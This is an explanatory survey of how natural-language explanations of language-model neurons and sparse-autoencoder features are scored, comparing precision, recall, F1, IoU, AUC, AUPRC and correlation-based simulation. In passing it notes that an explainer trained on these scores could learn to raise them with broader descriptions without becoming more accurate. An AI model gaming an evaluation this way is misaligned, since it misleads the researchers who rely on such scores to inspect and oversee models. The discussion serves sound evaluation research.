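# Scoring Natural Language Explanations of Model Internals

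## What is explained, and when a description is too broad, too narrow or vague

Some interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, write short plain-language descriptions of a network's parts. For example, they might describe one part of a language model as responding to the names of months and another as responding to closing brackets. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, list safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as things people would like to use such descriptions for. All of these uses depend on the descriptions being right. Large models have far too many parts for people to check one by one, so researchers score the descriptions automatically, mostly with other language models.

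### Neurons, features and the explain-then-score procedure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation vector for every token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A neuron is one position in this list, and its activation on a token is the number at that position.

Early researchers tried to describe neurons directly. But Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space (a weighted mix of neurons) instead of its own neuron.

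A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for recovering those directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the usual baseline. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

and a decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is much longer than x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. This produces a large dictionary of directions, a few of which add up to any given activation. Each entry of z is a feature. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant that drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million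 features on GPT-4.

Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic explanations of features are still often too broad and overlook multiple meanings. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for neurons, features and anything else in a network whose activation on an input is a single number. The term is useful because most scoring schemes treat all of these alike.

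The standard procedure goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and then scored its own descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, run a later version, in three steps:

1. They pass 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and record where each feature activates.
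2. For each feature they show an explainer, here the language model Llama 3.1 70b, 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. The explainer writes a short description.
3. They give the description to a scorer, usually another language model, which uses it to predict which of a fresh set of texts activate the feature. Their main comparisons use 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature.

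Writing the descriptions this way costs about $200 per million features. The texts used in the last step have to differ from those the explainer saw. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on this because a description can overfit, matching only the examples it was written from.

### Three things an explanation can be about

Most explanations state which input texts activate a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such an explanation as a readable approximation of the function from an input to the unit's activation. A description of a second function, from the unit's activation to the model's output, states what the unit causes.

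A unit's effect on the model can differ from what a description of its inputs would suggest. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences, and "activates on periods" is true in both cases. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but activates on no easily described kind of text. An input description of this feature scored 0.6 when a scorer used it to sort activating from non-activating texts, where guessing would score 0.5. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a unit encodes from information that the model uses. A neuron may activate on every mention of a year but have no effect on what the model writes about years.

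An explanation can also be about a single activation, describing what the model's internal state contains at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to put an activation vector into words and a second to rebuild the vector from those words. Such an explanation doesn't generalise over texts, so it has no set of inputs to cover. Its errors are also different. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king whom the passage never mentions. "Something about a dynasty" would have been true but less informative.

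### Precision, recall and the "don't stop" feature

Under the strict reading, an explanation of a unit's inputs describes all and only the texts that activate the unit. Huang and colleagues let an explanation E stand for a set of texts, and count E as correct if the unit's activation is above zero on exactly those texts. E then works as a classifier that predicts whether a text activates the unit, but not how strongly. Paulo and colleagues defend ignoring activation strength for SAE features because these features are at zero nearly all the time, so knowing when a feature is on accounts for most of the variation in its activation.

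A classifier can go wrong in two ways, and two numbers keep track of them:

- **Precision** = texts that E covers and that activate the unit ÷ texts that E covers.
- **Recall** = texts that E covers and that activate the unit ÷ texts that activate the unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some researchers treat the unit as the predictor and the concept as the ground truth, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall. Readers of the original papers will therefore need to check which convention each one uses.

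A standard example of the two errors is the "don't stop" neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in the full paper on the OpenAI project, credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering it and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later wrote that the neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that an explanation covering every "stop" got a high score. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, an open-source research group, instead presented the example as an SAE feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

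Suppose, using invented counts, that this feature activates somewhere in 100 of 10,000 text sequences, and that four explainers have each written a description of it.

| Description | Covers | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on the 9,900 non-activating sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact): "stop after don't or won't" | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (broad): "the word stop" | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.97 |
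| C (narrow): "stop after don't" | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D (vague): "common words in everyday writing" | 8,000 | 100 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.20 |

B and D both have perfect recall, but so would a description that covered all 10,000 sequences. That description's precision would be 0.01, the share of sequences that activate the feature, and D's is only slightly higher at 0.0125. Real features are even rarer, and Paulo and colleagues report that most of theirs activate on under 0.1% of the data. If only 10 sequences activated the feature instead of 100, and D still covered the same 8,000, its precision would drop to 0.00125 while its recall stayed at 1. The statistic used to combine precision and recall into a single score determines how heavily B, C and D are penalized.

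The last column gives specificity in the statistical sense, which is the share of non-activating inputs that a description correctly leaves out. In everyday speech, a specific description is one that rules a lot out. The two senses are easy to confuse, and Paulo and colleagues use both in one paragraph, where descriptions drawn from the strongest activations have "higher specificity" and are "more concise and specific". In the table, C is more specific than A in the everyday sense, but their statistical specificity is the same. B scores 0.97 even though three quarters of the sequences it covers are non-activating, because those 300 errors are few compared with the 9,600 sequences without "stop" that it correctly leaves out.

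Whether a description is too broad or too narrow depends partly on the examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues compared explainers given only a feature's strongest activations with explainers given a sample of all its activations. For one feature, the strongest activations led to a description about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 in the same sorting test as before. The wider sample led to a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample led to a worse description. The strongest activations produced a good description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession", which scored 0.54.

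A description written from strongly activating text can be both too narrow and too broad, missing some texts that activate the feature and covering many that don't. In *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons with several meanings, the first-pass explanations from such text are broad and need refining. An explainer given only strongly activating text may leave out "won't", which activates the feature more weakly. It also isn't given the many occurrences of "stop" on which the feature stays at zero, so nothing in its input shows that the negation matters. Huang and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they tested 300 of the OpenAI project's best-scoring explanations, with an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

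### Three kinds of vagueness

People call a description vague for at least three reasons, and only one of them shows up directly in a table like the one above.

**D is too broad.** Its limits are reasonably definite, but they include nearly everything. The sentence about prepositions and articles has the same fault. Some researchers now instruct the judging model to check for it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating feature explanations, prompts its judging model to be cautious about labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words", and to give an unusably broad label a score of 1.

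**Hedged alternatives.** A description can offer several guesses without committing to any. The explainer prompt of Paulo and colleagues forbids lists of possible interpretations, but one of their published descriptions starts with proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts and ends "with varied applications and contexts". A description can still be exact if it contains "or", as description A is, because the feature responds to both phrases. The judging prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* sensibly accepts a comma-separated list only if the items describe one unified property.

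A subtler hedge has the form "a general thing, specifically a narrower thing". Huang and colleagues cite "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether it includes question marks. In the running example, "the word stop, specifically after don't" could mean either B or C. A scorer who reads it as B for texts that activate the feature and as C for all other texts will give it a precision and recall of 1, the same as A.

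A description is vague when it is unclear which texts it covers. By Huang and colleagues' count, more than 30% of the OpenAI project's neuron explanations contain the phrase "related to". One of their examples is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both. For the feature here, the equivalent would be "language related to stopping". Its precision and recall cannot be measured until someone decides whether it covers texts like "halt" and "Don't give up". In practice the scorer decides this separately for each text, and a charitable scorer can always find a reading on which the description agrees with the text. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, which makes the measurement cleaner but also means that a description is not penalized for being vague.

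One way to reduce vagueness is to replace ordinary prose with a formal language. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the explainer write patterns that match exact strings, variants of a word or members of a category. Description A would become something like ([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:], which leaves little room for a generous reading. In the paper's tests, these patterns were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 and 55 for the two prose methods. However, a category such as [:field color:] is no more precise than the word "color", and a language model still judges what belongs in it.

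Two questions therefore apply to any method of scoring explanations. The first is what score it gives D. D is true of every text that activates the feature but gives a reader almost no information, so a method that scores it well is rewarding something other than information. The second is how someone could raise the score without making the description more accurate or more informative. Doing so is gaming, and it doesn't require bad intent. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as a feedback signal for training explainers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already train theirs on how well the second model rebuilds the activation. An explainer trained this way can learn any easy method of raising its score, whether or not its developers know about it.

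## How the choice of statistic treats broad and narrow descriptions

Precision and recall together show that description B ("the word stop") is too broad and that C ("stop after don't") is too narrow. But most researchers report a single number per description, and some common statistics give B almost the same score as the exact description, A.

### Activation vectors and concept vectors

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 statistics in a framework they call NeuronEval, which uses two vectors over the same inputs. The activation vector contains the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector contains a number between 0 and 1 for how far the description applies to each input, such as the share of human raters who say it does. Nearly all published scores for descriptions of a unit's inputs are functions of these two vectors, even when the procedures look unrelated. For example, many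 researchers show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. The share of "yes" answers measures only recall, because nobody checks the description against images that leave the neuron inactive. In the OpenAI project, the concept vector contained a language model's predictions of the activations, and the score was their correlation with the real values.

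Evaluations within this framework differ in their statistic, the source of their concept vector (human raters, a labelled dataset, a model, or text written to fit the description), their granularity (one number per token, per pixel or per whole input) and their dataset. This section is mostly about the statistic, although the dataset matters nearly as much.

The paper's opening example is a neuron that activates only on pets. The dataset has six pictures: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. The activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all ones. The last column below shows intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

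| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet". Only IoU scores the correct description, "pet", above all the others.

### F1, IoU, AUC and AUPRC

IoU has a close relative in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Write TP for the activating inputs that a description covers, FP for the non-activating inputs it covers (false alarms) and FN for the activating inputs it misses. Then

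IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

Since F1 always rises when IoU rises, they rank any set of descriptions in the same order. The F1 and IoU scores below are for the "don't stop" feature, which activates in 100 of 10,000 sequences. Plain accuracy, the share of all sequences that a description classifies correctly, is there for comparison.

| Description | TP | FP | FN | F1 | IoU | Accuracy |
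|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (broad) | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| C (narrow) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| D (vague) | 100 | 7,900 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

F1 and IoU give D very low scores, as one would want. Accuracy also ranks D last, but it hardly penalizes B. A description that covered no sequences would have an accuracy of 0.99, higher than B's.

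Scorers often give a graded answer, such as a probability that the text activates the unit. F1 and IoU then need a threshold for what counts as a "yes". Two other statistics avoid choosing one by considering every threshold:

- **AUC** is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of non-activating inputs that the description covers). It equals the chance that a random activating input gets a higher prediction than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half.
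- **AUPRC** is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With thresholds in descending order, it is the sum of (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)·Pᵢ, where Rᵢ and Pᵢ are the recall and precision at threshold i.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the data, but an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. If 1% of cases are positive, that AUPRC is 0.01.

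### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels Tests

Oikarinen and colleagues test which statistics can detect the two errors by damaging a unit's correct concept vector and recomputing the score. The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 in the vector to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad.

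A sound statistic should fall in both tests. The size of the fall isn't important, so they count any fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and report the share of units on which it happens. To pass, a statistic needs more than 90% in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones. The real units come from eight settings, including image classifiers and the output neurons of GPT-2 models. The simulated units match their concept perfectly and activate on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. These are some of the results on real units:

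| Statistic | Missing labels: score falls | Extra labels: score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
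| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Five of the 18 statistics pass: Pearson correlation (how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together), cosine similarity (the same calculation without first subtracting each list's average), AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Eleven fail and two are borderline. Recall scores 0% on extra labels because covering more inputs can never lower it. Precision scores close to chance on missing labels because deleting a random half of the labels doesn't change precision on average.

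The pass mark applies to averages, so a statistic can pass despite poor results in some settings. In the Missing Labels Test, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of the output neurons of a model that classifies pictures of places. Correlation fell for more than 97% of units in every setting, so its pass is more reliable.

Random labels are an unrealistic model of a bad description, because people don't write descriptions that combine a concept with random images. A second version of the Extra Labels Test, run on an image classifier, therefore replaced each class with the smallest category that contains it in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Correlation, F1 and IoU again fell for over 99% of units, and recall fell for none. The same statistics failed as before, but less badly. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units, compared with 0% with random labels, probably because a real superclass often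 more than doubles the number of labels. In a separate check with random labels, balanced accuracy fell for 24% of units when the number of labels was doubled and for 64% when it was tripled.

### Why rare activation hides false alarms

Most of the failures have one cause, which is that units activate rarely. Take a perfect description of a unit that activates on a share γ of inputs. The Extra Labels Test adds as many false alarms as there are activating inputs, so half of what the description covers is now wrong. Precision drops by 1/2, IoU by 1/2 and F1 by 1/3, however small γ is. Accuracy drops by only γ. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall, which stays at 1, and the accuracy on non-activating inputs, so it drops by

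γ / (2(1 − γ)).

For the "don't stop" feature, γ is 0.01, and the 100 new false alarms among 9,900 non-activating sequences lower balanced accuracy by 0.005. If the feature activated in only 10 sequences, 10 false alarms among 9,990 would lower it by 0.0005. Half of the description's positive predictions would be wrong, but it would still score above 0.999. AUC has the same problem, because it equals balanced accuracy when a description gives only yes-or-no predictions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how pipeline choices affect scores, still uses AUC to measure how well a scorer separates activating from non-activating text.

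Whether a statistic passes depends partly on the cutoff. On the output neurons of one image classifier, balanced accuracy fell enough to pass for 23% of units at a cutoff of 0.001, but for 99.8% at 0.0001. Still, for any cutoff above zero, balanced accuracy fails on units that are rare enough, whereas F1 passes at every frequency as long as the cutoff is below 1/3. A difference of 0.0005 is also of little use in practice, because a few mistakes by the scorer would outweigh it.

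A more serious objection concerns AUPRC. Oikarinen and colleagues appeal to the common view that AUC suits imbalanced data badly and AUPRC suits it well. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this view is wrong as a general rule. They prove that

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − γ)·E[FPR(t) / P(t)],

where t runs over the predictions for activating inputs, FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and P(t) is the share of all inputs with predictions above t. AUC therefore counts all false positives equally, and AUPRC gives more weight to those at high thresholds, where the classifier says "yes" to few inputs. Which is better depends on which mistakes matter, and imbalance alone doesn't settle it.

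For descriptions, I-know-it-when-I-see-it judgments aside, the mistakes that matter are easy to name.

A description like B applies as strongly to "stop" alone as to "don't stop", so its false positives occur even at the highest threshold. AUC subtracts at most B's false-positive rate, which is only 0.03. AUPRC first divides that rate by 0.04, the share of sequences that B covers, and so subtracts 0.75, leaving 0.25, which is B's precision. The extra weight on false positives suits this purpose, even if class imbalance is the wrong reason for it.

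### The mix of test inputs

A statistic that passes both tests can still give a vague description a high score if the test inputs are unrepresentative. Suppose a researcher scores the four descriptions on 100 activating sequences and 100 random non-activating ones, instead of on all 10,000. C's F1 stays at 0.75. B now covers only about 3 non-activating sequences, so its F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.99. D covers about 80 non-activating sequences, and its F1 rises from 0.02 to 0.71, close to C's. A description that covered every sequence would get 0.67.

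*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by calling every case positive. Its score is then near 0 when positives are rare and near 1 when they are very common. An explainer trained on F1 with a balanced test set could therefore raise its score by writing broader descriptions. Correlation gives no credit for a description that covers every case, because a constant concept vector can't vary with anything else. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend MCC, the yes-or-no version of correlation, on similar grounds, because it is high only when a classifier does well on true and false positives and true and false negatives.

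But correlation also depends on the mix of test inputs. In top-and-random sampling, half of the inputs are among the unit's strongest activations and the other half are random. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each, the share of units on which correlation detected extra labels dropped from 99.9% to 60.3%. In the running example, 25 random sequences would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 300 that B wrongly covers. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found such low precision and recall among the OpenAI project's best-scoring explanations.

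Researchers oversample activating inputs because random samples contain so few of them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how quickly each statistic settles as the sample grows. With probability 1 − δ, the error of an accuracy or IoU estimate is below

√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of inputs that count towards the statistic. For accuracy, n is the whole sample. For IoU, it is only the inputs that activate the unit or fit the description. With 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.014 for the accuracy of description C but 0.14 for its IoU. If the feature activated in 10 sequences and the description covered no others, the bound on IoU would be 0.43. Accuracy settles fastest for the same reason that it misses false alarms, namely that it counts thousands of easy rejections.

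Importance sampling allows oversampling without the bias. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) favor the images likely to be most informative, then weight each one to correct for how often it was drawn relative to a uniform draw. An image drawn ten times too often counts a tenth as much. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels to estimate the correlation with similar error. Together with a better way of combining the answers of unreliable raters, it cut the estimated cost of their human study from $108,000 to $720. Top-and-random sampling could use the same kind of correction.

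### Units whose function is known

The label tests only measure whether a score moves in the right direction. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each statistic distinguishes the right description from many wrong ones. They used units whose function they knew, mostly output neurons of classifiers, such as a "lizard" neuron that should respond to lizards. They scored more than a million pairs of units and descriptions and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They measured this by the AUPRC of the ranking, or meta-AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

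Correlation had the highest average score across ten settings (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Recall averaged 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling averaged 0.66. Precision averaged 0.80, almost as high as F1, even though it fails the Missing Labels Test.

The choice of wrong descriptions makes a great difference. When the candidates were the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet picture dataset, recall had a nearly perfect meta-AUPRC of 0.999, since classes such as "lizard" and "teapot" are easy to tell apart. When the researchers added broader categories and units for them, recall fell to 0.08 and top-and-random correlation fell from 0.999 to 0.44. Ordinary correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. A scoring method can therefore look excellent when none of the candidate descriptions is true but too broad.

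### What a sound statistic can still miss

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a statistic to be reliable. Cosine similarity passes both tests, but it depends on a unit's average activation. Its meta-AUPRC fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation of a set of units, a shift that the next layer of a network could cancel. Correlation didn't change, so they prefer it. They are also cautious about the ranking results, because output neurons may differ from the hidden units that researchers want to explain.

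F1 and IoU do not measure how strongly a unit activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructs 80 artificial features that activate strongly on one type of scene, moderately on a second and not at all on a third. Each has a correct explanation and a false one that swaps "strongly" and "moderately". Both explanations cover the same scenes, so no statistic based only on yes-or-no coverage can distinguish them.

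Statistics also can't count false alarms that the dataset doesn't contain. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. B would also get a perfect score in a dataset where every "stop" followed "don't" or "won't".

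The framework also leaves out a unit's effect on the model's output, so a description gets the same score for two units with identical activations but different effects.

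## Simulation scoring by predicting activations token by token

Bills and colleagues introduced the first automatic method for scoring explanations of language models in May 2023. They called it simulation because the scorer imitates the unit by predicting its activation for every token of a text, given only the explanation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations, one of the few statistics that detect both descriptions that are too broad and those that are too narrow. In practice, the score depends heavily on which texts researchers test on and which model makes the predictions.

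### The procedure and the formula

In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator, as researchers call the scorer in this method. The neurons were those of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describe the steps for one neuron:

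1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and find the five with the neuron's highest activations.
2. Set negative activations to zero and rescale the others to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with each token's number beside it, and have it write a short explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts without the numbers. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
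4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The prediction in the third step is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each. If GPT-4 gives 70% to 0, 20% to 5 and 10% to 10, the prediction is 2.

Write a for the real activation on a token, p for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages. The score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² ),

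where each sum runs over all tokens of all test excerpts pooled together. The square of r is the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64% of the variation, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

Rescaling the predictions has no effect on the score. As Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out,

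r(a, αp + β) = r(a, p)

for any positive α and any β. The β disappears when the average is subtracted, and the α cancels because it appears both above and below the line. This is convenient, because a description like "stop after don't or won't" contains nothing about the size of the activations. It also means that the score ignores how confident the simulator is. A simulator that predicts 0.1 on every matching token and 0 elsewhere does as well as one that predicts 10 and 0. Other changes usually do affect the score, for example squaring every prediction.

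There are two ways to obtain the predictions. In the all-at-once variant, the prompt contains the whole excerpt with a placeholder after each token, and the researcher reads off the simulator's probabilities at all the placeholders in one pass. In the token-by-token variant, the simulator produces a separate answer for each token. Paulo and colleagues estimated what each would cost for 100,000 features, with 100 texts per feature:

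| Variant | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70b | Cost with Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Token-by-token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper variant needs the model's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, which the providers of the best closed models did not offer. For a similar reason, Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as a simulator and used a version of GPT-3.5 instead. Most researchers have computed simulation scores on only a handful of texts, also because of the high cost.

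### The 2023 results

Most explanations scored poorly, with an average score of 0.151. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Huang and colleagues later challenged even the high-scoring explanations.

Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. They also improved with more capable explainers, although GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on the paper, that scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the model being explained was larger.

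A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that the explainer missed it, or that the simulator applied it badly. One experiment suggests that the neurons were a large part of the problem. The team started with random directions in activation space. For each one, they repeatedly generated an explanation, used it to simulate activations, and adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation. In layer 10, the final directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently explain and simulate some directions well. But the comparison favors the directions, because the team had optimized them for this score.

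Chen also provides evidence that a newer simulator raises scores only a little. On 400 of the OpenAI project's neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text, reached 0.197 with the same explanations and excerpts.

The OpenAI team also compared correlation scores with a more direct test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. The two agreed reasonably well, and correlation took much less compute, so the team mostly used correlation.

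### Why top-and-random sampling favors broad descriptions

The OpenAI project tested explanations on samples of five random excerpts and on samples that also included five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly. The second method, top-and-random sampling, became standard.

Random excerpts alone are nearly useless for rare features. The "don't stop" feature activates in 1% of sequences, so 95% of the time, five random sequences contain no activation and the correlation is undefined. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team also added the strongest excerpts to learn how well the method would work if each unit had only one meaning, since no short explanation fits a polysemantic neuron.

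The drawback is a bias towards broad descriptions. The table below gives the correlations for the four descriptions of the "don't stop" feature, with each whole sequence counted as either active (1) or inactive (0). The last column uses a sample of 50 random activating sequences and 50 random inactive ones.

| Description | All 10,000 sequences | 50 activating and 50 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A (exact): "stop after don't or won't" | 1 | 1 |
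| B (broad): "the word stop" | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| C (narrow): "stop after don't" | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| D (vague): "common words in everyday writing" | 0.05 | 0.34 |

B and C change places. The reason is easiest to see from two special cases of the formula for yes-or-no data. If a description misses no activating sequences, as with B and D, then

r = √(precision × specificity),

where specificity is the share of inactive sequences that the description correctly leaves out. If a description has no false alarms, as with C, then

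r = √(recall × share of left-out sequences that are inactive).

B's specificity is 0.97 in both samples, but its precision rises from 0.25 on the full data to 0.97 on the balanced sample, because 50 random inactive sequences contain only one or two stray uses of "stop". D's precision likewise rises from 0.0125 to 0.56. C's recall stays at 0.6, but the activating sequences it misses go from 40 of the 9,940 sequences it leaves out on the full data to 20 of 70 on the balanced sample.

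B overtakes C well before the sample is balanced, once activating sequences make up about 4.5% of it. At 80%, B scores 0.98 and C scores 0.48. This bias made correlation fail Oikarinen and colleagues' Extra Labels Test under top-and-random sampling. EleutherAI raised the same objection to simulation in 2024.

Real simulators predict every token, and this changes the result for D. Suppose each sequence has 64 tokens, the feature activates on a single "stop" in each activating sequence, and D covers "stop" plus half of all other tokens. Over the 6,400 tokens of the balanced sample, B then scores 0.99, C scores 0.77 and D only 0.09. D has many false alarms inside the activating sequences, while B has almost none because few of those sequences contain a second "stop". Predicting token by token therefore heavily penalizes descriptions that only name a general topic, but does little to penalize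 those that name the right word and leave out its context.

With only five random sequences, as in the OpenAI project, 86% of draws include no stray "stop", and in those draws B gets the same score as A.

Small samples also make scores noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator in 2026 and repeated the scoring with different random draws of activating examples. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the explanations changed the scores little. Researchers can therefore inflate a score, deliberately or not, by trying several samples and reporting the best result.

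### What the simulator adds to the score

A simulation score depends on both the explanation and the simulator. Chen scored explanations of 49 GPT-2 features on new excerpts from web text. With the same explanations and texts, the average score was 0.331 when Jev was the simulator and 0.194 when an open model with 8 billion parameters was. Scores from projects that use different simulators are therefore not comparable.

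Lee and colleagues picked neurons whose explanations had scored above 0.35 in the OpenAI project, had GPT-4 explain them again with the original prompt, and used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new explanations scored only 0.23 on average. Two likely causes are the weaker simulator and the selection of neurons, since neurons picked for their high scores will include some that scored high the first time by chance.

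A simulator could also score well without using the explanation, by guessing that rare words and names are more likely to activate a neuron than "the" or "of". The standard check is to give the simulator a shuffled explanation, one that belongs to another unit. In Chen's test this reduced Jev's average score from 0.331 to 0.013 and the open model's from 0.194 to 0.019, so the explanations accounted for nearly all of the score. The check may slightly understate the role of guessing, because a wrong explanation, unlike no explanation, draws the predictions to the wrong tokens. Guessing from the layout of the data is a separate problem. In OpenAI's files, for example, the order of the sequences alone predicts activations better than GPT-4 did.

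Charity is harder to measure. If a simulator is given "language related to stopping" and infers that the unit probably responds to the literal word, it will make the same predictions as for B, and the vague description will also score 0.97. The score doesn't show that the simulator supplied the missing detail. Testing a shuffled explanation doesn't reveal this either, because the simulator can only fill in the details of a description that is roughly right.

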